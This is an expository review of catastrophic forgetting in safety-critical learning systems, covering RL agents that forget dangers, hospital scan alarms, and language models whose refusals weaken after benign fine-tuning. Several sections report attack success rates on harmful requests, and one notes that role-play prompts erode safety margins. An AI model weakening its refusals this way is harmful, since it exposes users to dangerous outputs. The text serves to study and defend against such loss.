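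The text classifiers had to meet a minimum balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class and so gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. That is a better choice than overall accuracy, but with a guaranteed balanced accuracy of 90%, the software could still miss 20% of dangerous scans if it got every ordinary scan right.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, certify the worst case. They worked with programs that learn to move around a small grid, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and labelled every move that could lead to harm. Their requirement applies separately to each position where at least one move is dangerous. For example, if three of the four moves there are safe, the program must give those three a combined probability of more than three-quarters. At least one safe move then has a probability above one-quarter, while the dangerous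 move's is below one-quarter, so a program that always takes its most likely move can't choose the dangerous one.

They then trained the programs on a second lake with the holes in different places and tested them again on the first. Each result is an average over ten runs.

| Method | Dangerous positions where the program still moved safely | Episodes with no fall |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% |
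| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

With EWC, being wrong in 6% of dangerous positions led to a fall in 40% of episodes, which shows how misleading an average can be. All three methods learned the second lake perfectly. SafeAdapt's certificate covers only safety. In another game, where the program had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, SafeAdapt stayed safe, but its score on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with no protection. SafeAdapt also needs a complete list of dangerous positions, and nobody can list every possible scan.

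The hospital could still certify each case separately. It would compute a region from its archived dangerous scans, then check the region on 300 other dangerous scans not used to choose it. If all 300 trigger the alarm for every set of weights in the region, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The general formula that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for limited samples would add a margin of about 7 percentage points. Unlike an ordinary test, this one covers every later update that stays in the region, so the test set doesn't become less reliable through reuse. The guarantee doesn't cover images from a different scanner, and no one has yet shown that the region would be large enough to be useful for a medical image network.

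*Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) derives upper bounds on forgetting that apply to any kind of model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) finds that such bounds are lower when the initial learning rate is smaller and when the gradients of old and new tasks agree. These results help explain what makes forgetting worse, but they concern expected error over a whole task rather than error on its rare cases.

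### What each method offers

The last column assumes that the hospital applies the method to its critical cases and not to an average over all its old data.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty (EWC) | Old weights and an importance for each | Nothing | Poorer learning where old and new cases share weights |
| Distillation | The old model and inputs to run it on | Nothing | Extra computing, and a risk of copying old mistakes |
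| Gradient projection | Stored examples of each critical case | No rise in error on the stored examples, if steps are small enough | An extra gradient per critical case at every step |
| Separate modules or adapters | Frozen old weights and a reliable way to choose | Unchanged outputs whenever the old module is in use | Extra weights, and missed cases when the choice is wrong |
| Old and updated alarms together | Both models in service | An alarm on every dangerous scan the old model catches | Both models' false alarms and about twice the computing |
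| Certified region | A network with usable bounds, and cases to certify | Correct answers on the certified cases after any update inside the region | Less room to learn, especially in deep networks |

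## Agents that stop meeting the dangers they learned to avoid

The actions of a robot or a game-playing program determine what data it gets. Once it has learned to avoid a danger, it stops encountering that danger, so its new training data no longer keep it from forgetting what it learned. The hospital's software, by contrast, does not affect which patients arrive, so about one scan in 1,000 shows the dangerous condition however well the alarm works.

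Such programs usually learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that can be negative. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. One common method is the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each possible action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one. Training moves the estimate for each action towards

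target = reward just received + γ × highest estimate for the next state

where γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Since the target includes an estimate for the next state, the effect of an accident spreads backwards gradually, first to the action that caused it and then to the actions before that. The agent keeps its recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

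### How avoiding a danger leads to forgetting it

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a simple game in which a DQN keeps repeating a fatal mistake. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. The game ends if the player falls off either end. A good policy is to go right when low on the hill and left when close to the top. The DQN soon learns to avoid falling, but with more training it starts moving right from every position and falls off again.

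At first the agent falls often, so the buffer contains many falls and the network learns that the edge is bad. As the agent improves, safe steps replace the old falls in the buffer. The network is now training on positions where being further right nearly always means more reward. The same weights produce its estimates near the edge, so those estimates can rise too, with no example of a fall to correct them. Once the estimate for stepping off is high enough, the agent falls again, learns from the new falls, and the cycle repeats.

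Keeping every past step only slows the forgetting. If an agent has 1,000 accidents in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, accidents make up 1% of its data after 100,000 steps but only 0.001% after 100 million. With batches of 32 steps, an accident then appears about once every 3,100 batches.

A heavier penalty for accidents doesn't break the loop, because a penalty of any size changes the weights only when a batch contains an accident. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found the same problem in the video game Pong, where they penalised an agent for trying to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Long after it had mastered the game, the agent still tried this about 1.2 times per 100 episodes. Making its choices less random didn't help while it was learning. The rate fell only when they switched learning off, to 0.3 per 100 episodes with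 random choices and to zero without them.

### A separate model of danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, stores examples of danger separately. Whenever the agent has an accident, the last few states before it go into a danger store and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe store. A second network, the fear model, learns to estimate the probability F that a state will lead to an accident within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. Half of each of its training batches comes from the danger store and half from the safe store, even if the agent hasn't had an accident for a million steps.

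The DQN then trains towards a lower target:

new target = old target − λ × F(next state)

The fear factor, λ, sets the size of the penalty. On the hill, λ was 40 and the fear radius was 5 steps. A state with a 10% estimated chance of leading to a fall therefore lost 4 points, more than the player could earn in four turns at the top.

The DQN can still forget about the edge. But if its policy drifts back towards the edge, the agent is penalized when it enters the danger zone, before it falls. This helps only if the agent still has time to turn back. Lipton and colleagues saw this in Cart-Pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. With a short radius, some runs went well, but others had many accidents because the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. They used a radius of 20 instead. To use this method on a machine,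 an engineer would have to know roughly how long the machine takes to recover from a mistake.

Penalising danger changes the agent's goal, so it could make the agent too cautious to do its job well. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Suppose that every reward is between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy for the original task enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. Then

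average reward of the best policy with fear ≥ average reward of the best policy without fear − λε

The proof starts with the original best policy, which would lose at most λε to the penalties. The best policy with fear earns at least as much after penalties, and removing the penalties can't lower its reward.

With λ at 0.5, the value used for Atari games, and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 40, the loss could be as high as 0.4, and if ε then reaches 2.5%, the bound rises to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. On the hill, where standing closer to the edge earns more reward, the best policy may well spend 2.5% of its time in danger.

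The theorem limits how much reward the agent loses through caution, but it sets no limit on accidents. It also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find or may later forget. A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks as the model gets more examples. However, the proof multiplies the fear model's complexity by 3,200 before dividing by the number of examples. If the model's VC dimension, the standard measure of complexity, is 1,000, the limit on its errors is meaningless until it has more than 3.2 million examples.

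The experimental results are better for the toy problems than for the Atari games. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the ordinary DQN settled into a constant rate of accidents, and the agents with a fear model did far better. For the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as an accident:

- In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored more points and had fewer accidents.
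- In Seaquest, it scored more points but had accidents about as often as the ordinary DQN.
- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it learned quickly, while the ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed.

The Freeway result is evidence of faster learning, since the ordinary DQN never learned anything it could forget. The Seaquest result is more worrying, because Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. Intrinsic fear only penalizes danger, so an agent will accept the penalty if the reward is high enough.

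### Storing what led up to the accident

A simpler remedy would be to replay accidents more often, as the hospital could with its dangerous scans. Lipton and colleagues tried this on the toy problems, but the agent did no better than the ordinary DQN. They think the agent also needs to learn about the danger zone around the accident.

Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) had more success in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* by also storing the steps before each event. Replaying only the accident corrects the estimate for the last action, but the agent may have gone wrong many steps earlier. Their method gives each important kind of event its own table, which holds the event and a fixed number of steps leading up to it. Each training batch takes a set share from every table. New entries replace old ones only within the same table, so if the agent stops having a certain kind of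 accident, its stored examples of that accident remain.

They tested this on a simulated obstacle course with spikes, lava and locked doors, storing the 50 steps before each event. The agent always started training in the same corner, but every 20 rounds they tested it from a starting point three squares away. With ordinary replay, it learned to finish the course from there, then lost the ability as training went on. The same happened with prioritised replay, which favours the steps with the largest errors. The agent that used event tables, including one for hitting spikes, kept improving.

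Kompella and colleagues suspect that the other agents followed one safe route past the spikes so often that they lost their estimates for the squares around it. Prioritised replay doesn't necessarily prevent this. A step that the network already predicts perfectly has no error, so the method may never sample it again, even after the policy has changed.

The test method matters as much as the results in the tables. An agent that started from its usual corner could keep finishing the course even if it had forgotten the nearby squares, so tests from there could miss the loss. Anyone testing a learning machine after an update should likewise start it in or near dangerous states, because it may seldom reach them on its own.

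*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) also gives evidence for keeping old experience. Its agents learn to predict what will happen around them. The researchers introduced an object after 500,000 steps and removed it after 1.5 million. Agents that kept their buffer of past experience showed no sign of forgetting the object, but prediction errors rose dramatically when the researchers emptied the buffer as they removed the object.

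Another approach is to put the agent back into dangerous situations. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the walls or another moving car. It still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, which they also thought was due to forgetting. They saved the starting positions of episodes that had ended badly and began some later episodes from them. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve. The car lost 1 point for a crash and gained 1 for reaching the target, so an unchanged average could mean both fewer crashes and fewer arrivals, which might be a good trade for a real car.

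### Staying safe while conditions change

In these experiments the task stayed the same and the agent's own improvement caused the forgetting. A machine in service may also wear out, break or get a new job. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested how well agents stay within safety limits through such changes. They used three simulated robots:

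- A two-legged "cheetah" earns reward for running fast but must stay below a speed limit. Every million steps it loses its front or back leg, or gets it back.
- A four-legged "ant" has a similar task and loses its front or back pair of legs.
- A robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then does all three again, with 2 million training steps for each. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the arm should not tip it.

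They compared eight methods. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no special protection. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID try to keep the expected safety cost below a limit. Two others try to prevent forgetting, one by penalising changes to important weights (EWC) and one by replaying old experience. The researchers' own two methods extend EWC to account for safety. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward, while CF-EWC gives less protection to weights that mattered during unsafe behaviour.

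The table shows their results for the cheetah, averaged over five runs. Forgetting is how much reward the agent had lost when it returned to a task, as a share of what it had gained by learning that task. The cost goes up by one for each step the cheetah spends above the speed limit.

| Method | Designed for | Reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward only | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
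| CPO | Safety | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | Safety | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | Safety | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | Remembering | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | Remembering | 505 | 0.17 | 667 |
| CF-EWC | Both | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 |
| Safe EWC | Both | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe methods tend to forget and that methods designed to remember tend to break safety limits. The second claim is well supported. EWC preserves whatever behavior earned reward, which here included speeding. With the ant, adding EWC to PPO raised the reward from 3,282 to 3,645 but also the safety cost from 9,181 to 11,062. Experience replay looks safe in the table mainly because the cheetah trained with it never learned to run fast, and the method ran out of memory on the other two robots.

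The evidence for the first half is weaker because it comes mostly from CPO. With the cheetah, CPPO-PID forgot no more than plain PPO. With the ant, CPO's forgetting was 0.30, while no other method exceeded about 0.05. Most agents were still improving at controlling the ant when the sequence ended, so they had less skill to lose.

Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost with both running robots, although its lead over CPO on the cheetah was well within the variation between runs. The arm was much harder. PPO, CPO and PPO with EWC completed 85% to 89% of its tasks. The three methods with the lowest safety costs, including Safe EWC, completed only 1% to 14%, so the arm had few chances to knock over a mug.

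The forgetting scores measure lost reward, so they can miss a loss of safe behaviour. Coursey and colleagues therefore also looked at the safety cost around each change of task. Under CPO, the cost rose sharply when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when it later returned to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They interpret both spikes as forgetting. The first may just be the difficulty of reaching past a mug in a way the arm had not yet learned. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised that task.

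The test was also lenient. The limits applied to average cost, so an agent could exceed them for a while and make up for it later. The agents were also told when the task had changed, whereas a machine with a slowly wearing joint would have to detect the change itself.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) found that EWC did not prevent forgetting even when the tasks were closely related. They trained a simulated car to park in a perpendicular space, then in two kinds of diagonal space, and finally in a parallel one, with 500,000 steps for each. The car reached a 100% success rate on the first three, but each time it began a new kind of parking, its success on the earlier ones fell. EWC only reduced these drops, and adjusting its settings made little difference. The car never learned parallel parking in this sequence, and when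 they reversed the order, it didn't learn any of the four.

They also looked at which weights EWC marked as important. These differed between kinds of parking when the car learned each kind separately. When it learned them in sequence, it relied on much the same weights for all of them, and a weight penalty works worst in that situation.

Anisimov and colleagues, whose certified updates kept an agent from falling through holes in a frozen lake, prevent it from forgetting dangers it no longer meets. They generate the list of dangerous moves from a rule, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe", so the list doesn't shrink when the agent stops making those moves. When they enlarged the lake to as much as 8 by 8 squares, the agent remained perfectly safe on the old lake and did only slightly worse on the new one. But a list couldn't cover every position of a robot with continuously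 moving joints, because there are infinitely many.

### From simulators to real machines

All these agents ran in games or simulators, except that Ferguson and Law also transferred their driving policy to a one-twelfth-scale model car. None controlled an industrial plant. The loop doesn't depend on the simulator, though. A controller that keeps the pressure in a tank within safe limits will also collect almost no data on dangerous pressures, and if it keeps training on the data it collects, its estimates for those pressures can drift. We can't infer from the rate in Pong how often it would then make a dangerous mistake.

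The remedies are harder to use on real machines than in games. Lipton and colleagues' agents filled their danger stores by having accidents, which did no harm in a game. On a real machine, the store would have to come from incident records, near misses or a simulator. Simulated accidents are only useful if the simulator is accurate in extreme conditions, where engineers have the fewest measurements to check it against. Ferguson and Law dealt with uncertainty about their model car by randomly varying the strength of its steering and throttle during training, and their preliminary results suggest that the policy adjusted to the real car within a few steps. That is encouraging for ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that the policy would remember how to avoid a crash if it kept learning on the road.

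## Language models that lose safe behaviour when trained further

An agent that avoids a danger keeps it out of its own training data. With a language model, people usually leave out the dangerous cases when they choose what to train it on next. For example, a company that wants its model to get better at maths collects maths questions, and hardly any of those call for a refusal.

The hospital might also run a chat assistant for patients, which mostly answers questions about appointments, bills and preparing for scans. Occasionally, a patient asking about parking mentions that his chest has felt tight since the morning, and the assistant has to tell him to call an ambulance. It also has to refuse if someone asks how to poison a relative. Both situations are rare but critical, and a training set built from last year's appointment questions may contain neither.

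### Harmless data that weaken refusals

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers supply prompts with the answers they want, and the computer minimises

error = − sum over the tokens of each answer of log(probability of that token)

Developers can teach refusals this way, by including dangerous requests with refusals as the answers. Later fine-tuning for a new task usually leaves those examples out. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines benign fine-tuning data as containing neither harmful content nor demonstrations of refusal. Training on such data does nothing to preserve the refusals. It also teaches the model to comply with requests, which puts refusals especially at risk because a dangerous request can look much like a harmless one.

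Bach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, which found that further training on a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. Training on ordinary instruction data also weakened it, even when nobody intended this.

The problem has persisted in more recent models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems made Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B substantially less safe, though harmful data caused a larger loss. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take spoken input, fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. However, the researchers had selected recordings for their similarity to harmful ones, so the maths result is a better guide to what an ordinary update does. The text models in these experiments are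 also small, and the largest commercial models may respond differently.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that further training on benign data disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers dangerous requests towards a refusal. If so, the safe behaviour may be fairly easy to restore, but someone has to notice first that it has been lost.

### Choosing which examples to train on

Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights), LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion) on four harmless tasks in a row: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They trained low-rank adapters, with one pass through each task. At each stage they gave the model 520 harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether its replies were unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of replies judged unsafe.

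The usual measure of forgetting did not detect LLaMA-3.1's loss of safe behaviour. With plain fine-tuning, the model's backward transfer on the tasks was +0.2 points, which indicates no forgetting. But the share of the 520 harmful requests that it answered unsafely rose from 3.2% (about 17) before any of this training to an average of 44.2% (about 230) over the four stages.

Their remedy is to leave out the training examples that pull hardest on the weights. For each batch, the computer does the following:

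1. It calculates the error on every example and sets aside those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
2. It calculates the gradient for each remaining example and measures the gradient's length.
3. It finds the median length and trains on the examples closest to it, up to 20% of the batch.

One experiment compared ways of choosing 3,000 of 15,000 general instructions for further training. The success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 rose from 2.1% to 18.4% when the chosen examples had the longest gradients, to 12.7% when they were chosen at random, and to 5.8% when they had moderate gradients. The examples with the longest gradients weren't dangerous. Many were classification or factual questions, with answers that averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences makes a large error when the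 target is one word, and correcting that error seems to undo part of its safety training.

The table gives attack success rates for the whole sequence, averaged over the four stages and three runs. The first row is from the earlier experiment.

| Training | Qwen2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 2.1% | 3.2% | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty for departing from the old model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
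| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA (a separate adapter direction for each task) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Shortest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Selection also helped against a second set of attacks, which Bach and colleagues tried on LLaMA-3.1. Moderate selection cut the rate from 27.8% to 5.0%, while EWC raised it slightly to 31.0%. Part of the benefit probably comes from training on fewer examples, since random selection achieved about a fifth of the improvement on Qwen2.5 and nearly half on the other two models. Choosing the examples with the shortest gradients was even safer, so Bach and colleagues suggest it for safety-critical uses, although it lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Moderate selection required 51% more computation.

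But with moderate selection, Qwen2.5 still gave unsafe replies about five times as often as before the training sequence, and LLaMA-3.1 nearly six times as often. The average for LLaMA-3.1 also has a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which the researchers attribute to differences between the training stages. Some stages must have been far worse than the 18.3% average, and an operator could have deployed the model after one of them. Earlier work found that refusals survive small random changes to the weights but collapse abruptly once the changes pass a certain size, so a good result after one update is weak evidence about the next.

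In the paper, better refusals did not always come with better retention of task skills. Moderate selection improved refusals on all three models but clearly improved retention only on Qwen3, where backward transfer was −4.3%, compared with −18.5% for plain fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5 the two methods were almost equal, and on LLaMA-3.1 selection did slightly worse (−1.7% against +0.2%).

For the hospital, this filtering rule could discard the most important training examples. Suppose engineers add ten new conversations in which the assistant should have urged a patient to call an ambulance and didn't. The filter would probably discard them, because the model makes large errors on them and the correct answer, "Call an ambulance now", is short. The engineers should let these conversations bypass the filter.

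Bach and colleagues designed their method for people who have no curated safe examples to add at each update. Hospital staff can produce such examples, because they can write a few hundred emergency messages in a week, which they couldn't do with scans. Replaying these messages is the obvious first step. The earlier work on the boundary also found that mixing safe examples into harmful training data could keep a model on the safe side. Messages written by staff may be tidier than those frightened patients type, so staff should base them on real ones where they can. The critical test set also needs its own emergency messages, because Bach and colleagues tested refusals and not emergency advice.

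### Why training on a model's own answers forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts how likely it is to give each one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used both methods to train Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can.

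Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at the same level of skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the language models' scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. When the new task was maths, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the older benchmarks.

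Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers move. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = sum over possible answers of old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

A toy experiment shows why on-policy training changes a model less than supervised training does. A network was trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, given a 4, it outputs 4 with probability 0.7, 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.2. On-policy training that rewards any even answer moves the 0.2 from 3 to the two even digits and keeps their ratio the same. Supervised training on the label "2", which is also correct, has to move the other 0.9 to 2.

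In the toy experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on a second task, recognising clothing. In the language models it accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the toy experiment, including one weighted by Fisher information, which is close to what EWC penalises. When the researchers used supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from staying close to the old answers, and it is only one way to do that.

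The six benchmarks cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming, but none tests whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The KL divergence is measured on prompts from the new task, so it could stay small even if the model's replies to people seeking help to poison someone changed greatly.

Among the models that Bach and colleagues trained on selected instructions, those that stayed closer to the original model's outputs also gave fewer unsafe replies. But when the researchers penalised departures from those outputs directly, the attack success rate barely changed, though a stronger penalty might have had more effect. It would be unwise to assume without testing that reinforcement learning protects refusals.

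### Learning from a demonstration without copying it

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers automatically, but many tasks have only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to learn from such examples on-policy, meaning that the model trains on replies it generates itself. The same model acts as a teacher, which is given a question and an expert's answer, and as a student, which is given only the question. The student generates a reply, and at each token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which keeps training stable.

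This works because the teacher answers in its own words. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights solved 42% of a set of tool-use tasks alone and 100% when it could see the demonstration. Seeing the demonstration also moved its answers only about half as far from its normal ones as fine-tuning on the same demonstrations did (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26).

A model trained with self-distillation on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. It answered 89% of the questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, it scored 98% and 80%.

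In one study, researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical questions without worked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its replies by about 29%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened replies by only about 9%. If training on short answers is what weakened refusals in the earlier work, self-distillation might preserve them, because the model never has to imitate a short answer. This still needs testing, since the study measured forgetting as an average over the same six benchmarks as *RL's Razor*.

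The method also takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, which learned too little from the demonstrations, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Models trained with it still lost some earlier abilities. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, describes the original method as prioritising maximum plasticity, because it treats the teacher's answer as the complete goal.

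### Keeping new knowledge outside the weights

Most deployed assistants avoid these risks because their weights don't change after release. In January 2026, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues still described AI systems as static after deployment, and benchmarks published later that year mostly test agents that store what they learn as text. A provider can still train its next model on data from the current one's use, but it can test the new model before release.

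*SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), a personal blog post, describes three forms of stored text in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a file of instructions that people maintain, notes that the software writes itself and deletes after 90 days, and summaries that replace the older parts of a long conversation. Other systems search stored conversations for relevant passages or keep the whole record in the prompt.

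This is a great advantage for refusals, because adding a note changes no weights and deleting it restores the earlier behaviour. Text can still affect safety while it is in the prompt. Bach and colleagues cite evidence that adding role-playing instructions, or removing a model's default instructions, can substantially reduce its margin of safety.

Stored text can also lose rare cases. According to the blog post, Codex's default summaries are meant to be brief. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy once in a long exchange about appointments, a brief summary could easily omit it. Staff can read the summary and correct it, which they can't do with a model's weights. The hospital could also keep allergies in a separate list that no summary replaces.

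### How close continual learning is

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues say that their method, self-distillation, supports true continual learning. Whether such claims are right depends partly on what counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for workplace tasks, includes both changes to a model's weights and changes to the text it stores. Self-distillation is real progress on updating weights, but the evidence comes from a sequence of three skills and an average over general benchmarks. Several tests now cover learning through stored text.

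Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents a series of related problems in each of six fields. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels and scores more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems:

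gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of earlier problems in its prompt, gained 25.4%, about a quarter of the possible improvement. More elaborate memory didn't help much. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full record gained 20.1% and cost $18.40 per run. A system that maintains a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% for $62.80, and one that extracts and retrieves individual memories gained 20.2% for about the same price as the full record. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them.

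Other studies also report harm from stored experience. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) found that memory often brought limited gains, and sometimes made agents worse, when the tasks weren't arranged to build on one another. *AdMem* (2026) reports that earlier memory designs often lowered performance because lessons from one task confused the agent on another. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin et al., 2026) compared ten configurations on ten models and found that an added memory system didn't reliably outperform the memory already in the agent's software.

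These results are evidence that models could not yet learn reliably during deployment by mid-2026. They are weaker evidence of how far away that ability is, because newer models may well score higher, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes a model's weights.

One task in *Continual Learning Bench* comes close to testing memory for rare events. An agent receives 90 radio readings and must maintain a map of every channel in use, including those that have long been silent. The best system showed its clearest learning on this task and one other, which is encouraging. But the score measures how much of the radio band the agent maps correctly, so forgetting a narrow channel lowers it less than forgetting a wide one.

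## What tests on medical and driving data have found

Researchers have tested continual learning on medical scans from changing scanners, on tissue samples and on recorded city driving. These tests are much closer to the hospital's problem than tests on handwritten digits or video games. But most report averages over a whole scanner, disease group or type of road scene, which can hide that a model has forgotten a rare but dangerous case.

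### When the scanners change

In *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* (2021), Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues ran an experiment much like the hospital's. They trained a network to outline parts of the heart in MRI images from Siemens scanners, then kept training it on a stream of images that shifted to GE, then Philips, and finally Canon scanners. Their method replays old images from a buffer of 128, which it fills with images that differ in visual style, such as contrast and texture.

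They scored the outlines with the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match:

Dice = 2 × area inside both outlines / (area inside the model's outline + area inside the expert's)

The table gives scores at the end of the stream, averaged over five runs except in the first row.

| Training after the first Siemens images | Siemens | GE | Philips | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 |
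| New images only | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| EWC | 0.786 | 0.738 | 0.792 | 0.850 |
| Replay, random buffer | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 |
| Replay, buffer balanced by style | 0.799 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.844 |
| All images together | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 |

Updating clearly helped on the Canon images. On the GE images, a network that had never trained on them scored 0.763, and most of the updated networks ended up scoring lower, even after training on them. The style-based buffer only brought the score back to its starting level. Training on all the images together gave the best result for every scanner.

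In a second experiment, the network had to find lung nodules in CT scans from four sources. Perkonigg and colleagues report that the network forgot the two less frequent sources when trained with a random buffer, but not when trained with their own method. The evidence is weak because the test sets for those two sources had only 26 and 18 images.

This experiment also showed a limit of choosing images by style, which detects changes in how images look but not changes in the disease. Nodules from the last source averaged 6.0 mm in diameter, compared with 8.3 mm in the other three, and every method did poorly on them. A hospital that filled its buffer by style would keep images from a good mix of scanners, but it would still have to reserve places for images of the dangerous condition. Every image in the experiment contained a nodule, so the results don't show how often the network would raise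 false alarms on healthy patients.

*Lifelong nnU-Net* (González, Ranem and colleagues, 2023) compared more methods on outlining the prostate, the heart and the hippocampus, a part of the brain. For the hippocampus, the network trained on three datasets in turn, and the table gives its final Dice scores out of 100.

| Training | First dataset | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 20.2 | 57.2 | 90.9 |
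| Distillation on new data | 3.9 | 46.0 | 90.9 |
| EWC | 88.0 | 86.1 | 31.9 |
| Replay | 88.2 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| All data together | 90.5 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

EWC kept the network from forgetting the first two datasets but left it too rigid to learn the third. In a hospital, such software would read scans from the old machines well but fail on scans from the machines in use. A weaker penalty might have helped, but González and colleagues point out that engineers can't tune it properly because they don't have the old data or know what data will come next. A weaker penalty worked better on the heart images, but that didn't show what strength would suit the other organs.

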